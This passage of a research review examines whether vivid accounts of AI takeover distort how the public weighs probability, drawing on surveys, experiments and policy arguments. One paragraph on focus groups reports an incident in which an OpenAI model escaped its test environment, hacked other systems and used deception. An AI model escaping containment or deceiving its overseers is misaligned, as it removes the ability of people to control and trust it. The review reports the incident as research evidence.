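The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that making risks more vivid did not reliably increase concern. But if the 95% confidence interval around 0.14 includes zero, it also includes 0.28, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The figure covers all 16 issues, so it doesn't show the effect of the superintelligence description alone.

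Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found stronger evidence that alarming material changes attitudes. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views. It made little difference among 718 Americans. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. The excerpts included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

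People who read this packet came to view AI's effect on society more negatively and to trust safety testing less. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if views about AI's effect on society had changed as if they had not. For trust in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to takeover.

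Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, but not with those of another group. They asked the same question about society both times but changed the questions about safety testing and loss of control, so some of the apparent change in views about testing could come from the questions. Readers could also guess what the packet was meant to do.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, which favours such campaigns, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. Someone who has just read a warning may feel that "more concerned" is the polite answer.

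### Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is

Concern can rise because people think a catastrophe is more likely or because they find it more upsetting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, took some steps towards separating the two. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

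Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31. That increase was about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the shorter scale, and was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

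Those ratings are hard to interpret because the question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A person could give a high rating because she thinks AI could destroy humanity, even if she doubts that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment, and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. However, they report the effect of the existential headlines on beliefs about existential risk only for capability. The result could therefore reflect a change in what people think is possible, in what they think is probable, or both.

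Participants rated existential catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms, but about equally significant if it happened. The similar significance ratings are odd, since existential catastrophe would end humanity and the immediate harms include misinformation and job losses. Participants could express little of that difference on a scale that stops at 10. People may also respond weakly to the number of victims, as they did when they saw pictures of pandas.

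The clearest rise in estimated probability was measured at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who completed both surveys.

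Most people moved less than that jump suggests. The two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only change in large steps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
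|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if people were responding to arguments they had not heard before. The talk's vividness may have contributed to the change, but nobody heard a less vivid version for comparison.

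The study had no control group, and its audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before it began was 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Those who answered had just listened to Soares for an hour and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, although their answers were anonymous. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the outcome.

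Experts' judgments of AI risk seem harder to change. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He randomly gave each one of four readings. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

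Field found no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect. The statements measured beliefs and concern rather than a numerical probability. Still, the written comments suggest that drama can put experts off. One expert objected that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

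### Support for policy

An older experiment measured all three outcomes. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger describes the experiment, which she ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. One group read a frightening article about AI risk, another read a hopeful one that emphasised efforts to reduce the risk, and a third read a mixture of the two. A control group read none of these.

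The frightening article raised perceptions of risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also most increased estimates of the likelihood of such a catastrophe within five and ten years. But support for a federal agency to regulate AI was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles were not significant. Readers found the hopeful article more credible, and it made them think regulation would be more effective. The frightening article raised support most for a proposed six-month pause in AI development.

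This suggests that the message that worries people most doesn't always win the most support for a policy. But Roniger warns against drawing firm recommendations from her study. She tested many outcomes without strong hypotheses and used only one article for each tone, so the articles may have differed in ways besides tone. The study also dates from the first years after ChatGPT appeared, so its percentages are a poor guide to opinion now.

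In another early experiment, Brewer and Wilson added pictures to short texts about AI in a national survey. Pictures of menacing AIs from films did not by themselves change opinions about developing, funding or banning AI, but they did when paired with particular texts.

A newer technique makes the reader the main character. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a distant risk affects their own lives. The experiments used AI as a writing tool, but the risks they covered did not come from AI. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to American science funding, and in the personalised story the main character waited 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

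Some participants used the system to write about the issue. Others read a ready-made story about it, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the first group scored than each of the other groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
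| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount, but policy support rose much more for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because opinions about satellites are less polarised. Opinions about AI takeover may also be less polarised, since Travis M. found no link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. But nobody has tried the technique on takeover. The measure of closeness also reflects how relevant a risk feels, which is more like concern than an estimate of probability.

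People may support regulation without fearing takeover. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservatives and liberals that a consultancy held in July and August 2026 to find persuasive messages about AI safety. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

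For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks had seemed like scaremongering in the first round, but now they seemed plausible.

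There was no control group, and other parts of the script changed between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Even if it does, the description of it was evidence as well as a vivid story. Someone who learns that an AI system has already escaped a test environment has good reason to consider a worse loss of control more likely than before.

### The case for talking about nearer harms

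Sunstein's theory suggests that a vivid account of human extinction should produce strong demand for regulation, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it mostly makes people stop listening. Their paper, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, is meant to find out how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, so they are not trying to play it down, but they have a campaign strategy to defend.

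Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for their view. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. And nothing in their own lives resembles a takeover, whereas a parent can easily imagine a child becoming dependent on a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI.

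A survey in October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. The aim was to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, though existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

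The method measures only relative appeal, so some theme must rank first and another last, whether all 18 messages would lead people to act or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on what people said about the messages and didn't observe whether anyone acted afterwards. The result is useful to a campaigner with room for only one message, but it doesn't show that stories about extinction have no effect.

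Other evidence suggests that the message has spread. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which 300 people listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. About a quarter named AI without prompting. In a comment on Roniger's post, a member of the Observatory gave the figures from its first two surveys as 7% and 12%. However, naming AI in a survey takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

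Concern about jobs might not mobilise people either. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, but they observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue. They also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, which tests mobilisation better than asking which message is most compelling.

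Campaigners may be able to warn about both existential risk from AI and its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk reduced concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had seen.

### Why these changes are not evidence of probability neglect

Suppose a taxpayer would pay $50 a year to prevent AI takeover, and $100 after a frightening talk. She is neglecting probability if she would now pay about $100 whether the chance of takeover was 1% or 20%. But she may instead think takeover is twice as likely, or care twice as much about avoiding it, and neither of those is neglect. A survey after the talk would probably find her more concerned in all three cases.

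A higher estimate of the probability doesn't show that someone is neglecting probability. A Harvard attendee who moved from 50% to 70% might consider the new figure when she votes, or ignore it as completely as she ignored the old one. Her estimate could also be far too high without any neglect, as it was for Love Canal residents who believed their neighbours.

The Engagious focus groups offer a little evidence against probability neglect, because participants dismissed catastrophic risks as long as they seemed implausible. But this also fits the risk-as-feelings account, since participants may have responded only to whether a catastrophe seemed possible. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give people different probabilities of takeover and compare their responses, which none of these experiments did.

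## Whether judgments of AI risk respond to the stated probability

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and one web search found no experiment that gave people different probabilities of AI takeover and compared their responses, with or without vivid descriptions. Such an experiment may still exist, because the searches did not cover PubMed or news archives. Indirect evidence comes from surveys of how much risk people would accept and studies of how they estimate AI risk numerically.

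### The risk people say they would accept

The closest evidence comes from a survey of 933 Australians in which some questions stated probabilities. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

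Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey and favours stricter regulation, does not report how many people would support the delay if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Without that number, readers can't tell from the 80% figure whether support depends on the size of the risk.

Refusing a 1% risk of catastrophe may not be probability neglect. Counting only her own lifespan, someone with 40 years left to live faces an average loss of 0.4 years and would almost certainly gain 20. But she may also care about everyone else who would die and about people not yet born. On expected value, she should refuse if the catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good, and it isn't odd to think human extinction would be that bad.

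Regulators are about as strict. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the UK nuclear industry considers the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. A 1% risk spread over 75 years is about 1.3 in 10,000 a year, just above the limit for unacceptable risk.

Noetel's headline result is less useful. He found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he says carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. Few respondents are likely to have had that figure in mind. "As safe as flying" mostly means "very safe", and someone could want that from AI without thinking about a probability.

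### The same answer at 1% and at 10%

Yes-or-no questions about AI policy can fail to reveal a strong response to probability. Suppose a voter values avoiding an otherwise certain AI takeover at $1 million, and two policies would each cut the risk by 90%, as in the Australian question. The first policy, safety testing, would cost her $200 in tax. The second, a ten-year delay, would cost her the equivalent of $20,000, mostly because medical treatments and income would arrive later.

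| Risk of takeover | Worth of the cut to her | Testing ($200) | Delay ($20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $900 | Yes | No |
| 1% | $9,000 | Yes | No |
| 5% | $45,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | $90,000 | Yes | Yes |

She takes full account of the probability, yet she supports testing in every row. A researcher who asked only about testing would find no difference between her answers at 1% and 10% and might conclude that she ignores the odds. But her answer about the delay changes once the risk passes about 2.2%, and the most she would pay rises roughly tenfold between 1% and 10%.

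Policies that cost respondents little, such as testing or a new regulator, are therefore poor tests of probability neglect. The delay is a better test, but only for people whose threshold for supporting it falls between the probabilities in the experiment. Someone who values avoiding takeover at $10 million would support the delay even if the probability of takeover were 1%.

### Numbers that depend on the question

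The probabilities people give for AI catastrophe may not reflect what they believe. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26% for the US population, though the most common answer was about 1%. In its poll two months earlier, which offered words instead of numbers, an estimated 66% thought extinction "not at all likely". The two results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier poll asked about the next 10 and 50 years. But few people who believed there was a 15% chance of extinction this century would call it "not at all likely".

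The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

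*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites the 750,000-fold drop as a reason to distrust the wording of the institute's later surveys of experts. The worry is reasonable, but the follow-up changed two things at once, and either the examples or the "1 in X" format may have drawn people towards tiny numbers. It is also unclear how much experts' answers would shift, since experts have usually thought about the question before.

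AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found a smaller effect in an informal poll about the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. People typed their answer in a text box, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem normal. People who used sliders changed their answers most often after reading an argument, possibly because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

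One of the poll's eleven arguments came nearest to stating a probability, saying that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction. It did worst at raising people's estimates, behind even a control argument about AI producing music. A commenter suggested that people moved towards the 5%, which was below participants' overall average of 24% and median of 11%. If so, a stated number does affect what people believe. But only about 45 people read each argument, and the music argument did fairly well, which suggests that much of the movement was noise.

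Wording matters to specialists too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked each AI researcher one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One asked about future AI advances in general, and another only about humans failing to control AI. In the survey's 2022 round, the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one, even though the general question covers the narrower outcome. People likewise offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against any cause. However, different researchers answered each question, and many answers were close to 5% or 10%, so a small difference between groups could have moved the median.

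Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. If others declined for the same reason, the results would overstate concern among researchers.

Several recent polls avoid these problems by not asking for a numerical probability, but this means they can't show how people use one. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 25% said AI presents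 a risk of human extinction within 20 years. Anyone who puts the chance above zero could agree with that, and Rethink Priorities estimates that about 87% of Americans put it above zero for the period to 2100, so most people evidently take "a risk" to mean more than a possibility.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) uses a better questionnaire. Respondents rate the likelihood of extinction from AI and its impact on separate sliders, then say whether society should speed up, maintain, slow or pause AI progress. Researchers could use the answers to check whether people who think extinction is more likely also want slower AI progress. But if people's estimates depend heavily on the response format, they are noisy measures of belief, and the noise would make the link look weaker than it is. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating the probability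 themselves, provided that people believe them.

### Disagreement among experts as a reason for doubt

People have good reason to doubt any single figure for AI risk. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers it effectively zero. Kestin and Soares report that among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the mean estimate was 16.2% and the median was 5%, so a minority gave very high figures.

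As when people distrust officials, even a little doubt about the stated probability can make responses vary less with it. A participant who thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 50%, but otherwise accepts the number she is given, should treat stated risks of 0.1%, 1% and 10% as about 5.1%, 5.9% and 14%.

People can also misunderstand what "catastrophe" means. In a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. 9/11 would qualify by Mueller and Stewart's estimate of its cost. Someone who hears "10%" and pictures human extinction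 has misunderstood the outcome, so her alarm doesn't show that she ignored the probability.

### Is the bar too high or the worry too great?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who dismiss AI risk are making a mistake, because they would need to be extremely sure that the risk is negligible. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He adds that an AI takeover could kill eight billion people and that leading scientists such as Stuart Russell take the danger seriously. He accuses the journal *Nature*, which called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" in a 2023 editorial, of lacking the expertise for such confidence.

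Price's rule takes probability into account by using the standard threshold, the cost of a precaution divided by the size of the loss, which falls as the loss grows. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. He doesn't say what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI.

Price's argument is weakest where he shifts the burden of proof to the critics, because the probability needed to justify a precaution also depends on what we would give up by taking it. Studying a risk takes few resources, so a very low threshold makes sense. Delaying advanced AI for decades could mean giving up a great deal, so it requires a higher probability. A loss as great as extinction also lowers the threshold so far that many far-fetched disasters would meet it. Price relies on experts to screen those out, yet he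 concedes that major figures in AI disagree.

An economic model supports him on spending. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who weighs rapid growth from AI against the chance that AI destroys humanity. The planner would spend heavily on safety even if that chance were low, and might forgo the technology if the risk could not be cut to zero. The second conclusion is less robust because it can fail if wealth can keep raising wellbeing without limit, since the gains could then outweigh the risk of extinction.

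Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that some dangers have a "charisma" that others lack. Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, is famous, while climate change seems like bad weather to many people in rich countries. They borrow from the psychologist Elke Weber the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Films add to our worry about AI without adding evidence, and Agar and Vilaça conclude that we risk worrying too much about AI and too little about the climate.

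They acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can't show that people worry too much about AI, only that some of the worry comes from something other than evidence. Such influences can also make people's level of concern more accurate. They accept that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film with implausible science, may have brought concern about the climate closer to the right level.

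Public opinion gives their conclusion little support. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and estimated that 58% of the population would name climate change and 9% would name AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about AI's immediate harms, but they did not measure concern about the climate.

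Both arguments assume that people could roughly estimate the probability of the danger. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what to do when they can't. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good basis for an answer. Under such uncertainty, the minimax rule (which he calls maximin) may be sensible after all.

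Sunstein supports using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up a great deal. These comparisons don't require a probability. If one gamble ends in either $100 or being shot, and another ends in either $50 or a slap on the wrist, a person can sensibly choose the second without knowing the odds. But a society that applied the rule to every conceivable catastrophe could spend everything it had on the first few and have nothing left for more likely harms.

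AI fits these conditions badly. Sunstein writes that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a "genuine catastrophe" is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he adds, "so be it". This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own conditions unless the measures sacrifice fairly little. Deciding which catastrophes are realistic enough to count as "genuine" also requires a judgment about probability.

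He concedes that complete uncertainty is rare and that people can often put limits on a probability. Those limits may be enough to make a decision. If the voter in the earlier example knew only that the risk of takeover was between 1% and 5%, she should support safety testing, which is worth its cost anywhere in that range. She would need a better estimate to decide about the delay, because her threshold for it, 2.2%, falls within the range.

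### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment to test whether vividness makes people neglect the probability of AI takeover needs twelve groups. Each group would read about one of two hazards, described vividly or plainly, with a probability of 0.1%, 1% or 10% over the next 50 years. One hazard would be a takeover that kills most of humanity, and the other would be a crop disease that kills as many people through famine. If vividness reduced sensitivity to probability equally for both hazards, the effect would not be specific to AI. If responses to takeover did not vary with probability even in the plain version, but responses to the crop disease did, distrust of figures about AI would be a more likely cause than vividness.

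The two descriptions of each hazard must contain the same facts. In Sunstein's study, the cancer described in gruesome terms was also described as more painful, so people may have paid more to avoid it because it was worse. A vivid account of a real AI incident would create a different problem by giving readers new evidence about the risk.

Participants would write in the most they would pay each year to remove the risk. A blank box avoids the gaps between answer options and the upper limit that spoiled the arsenic experiments. The question would ask about removing the whole risk, though that is unrealistic, because "halving" it would sound the same at every probability and might itself produce answers that don't vary with the probability. A second question could ask how long a delay they would accept in AI development, or in growing a vulnerable crop.

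All participants would see the stated probability on a scale beside the same familiar events, because people struggle to judge a small number in isolation. Afterwards, they would say how likely they thought the hazard was. Nobody knows the true probability of AI takeover, so to avoid deceiving participants, researchers would have to ask them to suppose that a figure is correct, or quote a real forecaster who gave it. Researchers shouldn't simply drop participants who disbelieve the figure, because if the vivid text makes people doubt the low numbers, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. They should report how vividness changes beliefs as well as payments.

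Testing three probabilities helps distinguish explanations that two would not separate. Suppose that removing a hazard that is sure to occur is worth $10,000 a year to someone, and that her weighting curve has g = 0.8 and d = 1 when the hazard is described plainly. The table shows the factor by which each tenfold rise in risk multiplies the amount she would pay.

| Effect of the vivid description | From 0.1% to 1% | From 1% to 10% |
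|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Adds $100 of dread at every probability | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Raises the curve (d = 10) | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Flattens the curve (g = 0.4) | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Makes her ignore probability | 1 | 1 |

Fixed dread mostly shrinks the first step, a higher curve mostly shrinks the second, and a flatter curve shrinks both.

### Why the interaction needs so many people

Testing whether people pay more at a probability of 10% than at 1% requires two groups. Four are needed to test whether vividness weakens that response, because the difference in payment must be measured with and without vividness and then compared. Each group's average contains random error, so with groups of equal size, the estimate of vividness's effect on the response has twice the error variance of the two-group comparison. Each group must therefore be twice as large to give the same precision.

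The interaction between vividness and probability is also likely to be smaller than the simple effect of probability. If vividness halves the response to probability, the interaction is half as large as the simple effect, so detecting it requires four times as many people per group. Combined with the doubling needed to estimate an interaction as precisely as a simple effect, this makes each group eight times as big. With four groups instead of two, the experiment needs 16 times as many people.

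The pooled arsenic results allow a rough estimate of how many people a study would need. Students who read the plain description offered 3.4 times as much when the risk was ten times higher. Suppose a vivid description halves this response on a logarithmic scale, to 1.8 times, and the natural logarithms of people's prices have a standard deviation of 1.5. Researchers would then need about 48 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of probability with the plain description. For the same chance of detecting the interaction between vividness and probability, they would need about 756, or 189 in each of four groups.

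The full design has twelve groups, so testing the interaction separately for each hazard and each tenfold step would take about 2,270 people. Testing whether vividness weakens the response more for takeover than for crop disease would take twice as many, even if the difference between the hazards were as large as the interaction. If half the participants ignored the stated figure because they didn't believe it, every effect would shrink by about half and the required sample would quadruple, to roughly 9,000 for the first test. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments on AI headlines, so a study of that size is expensive but feasible.
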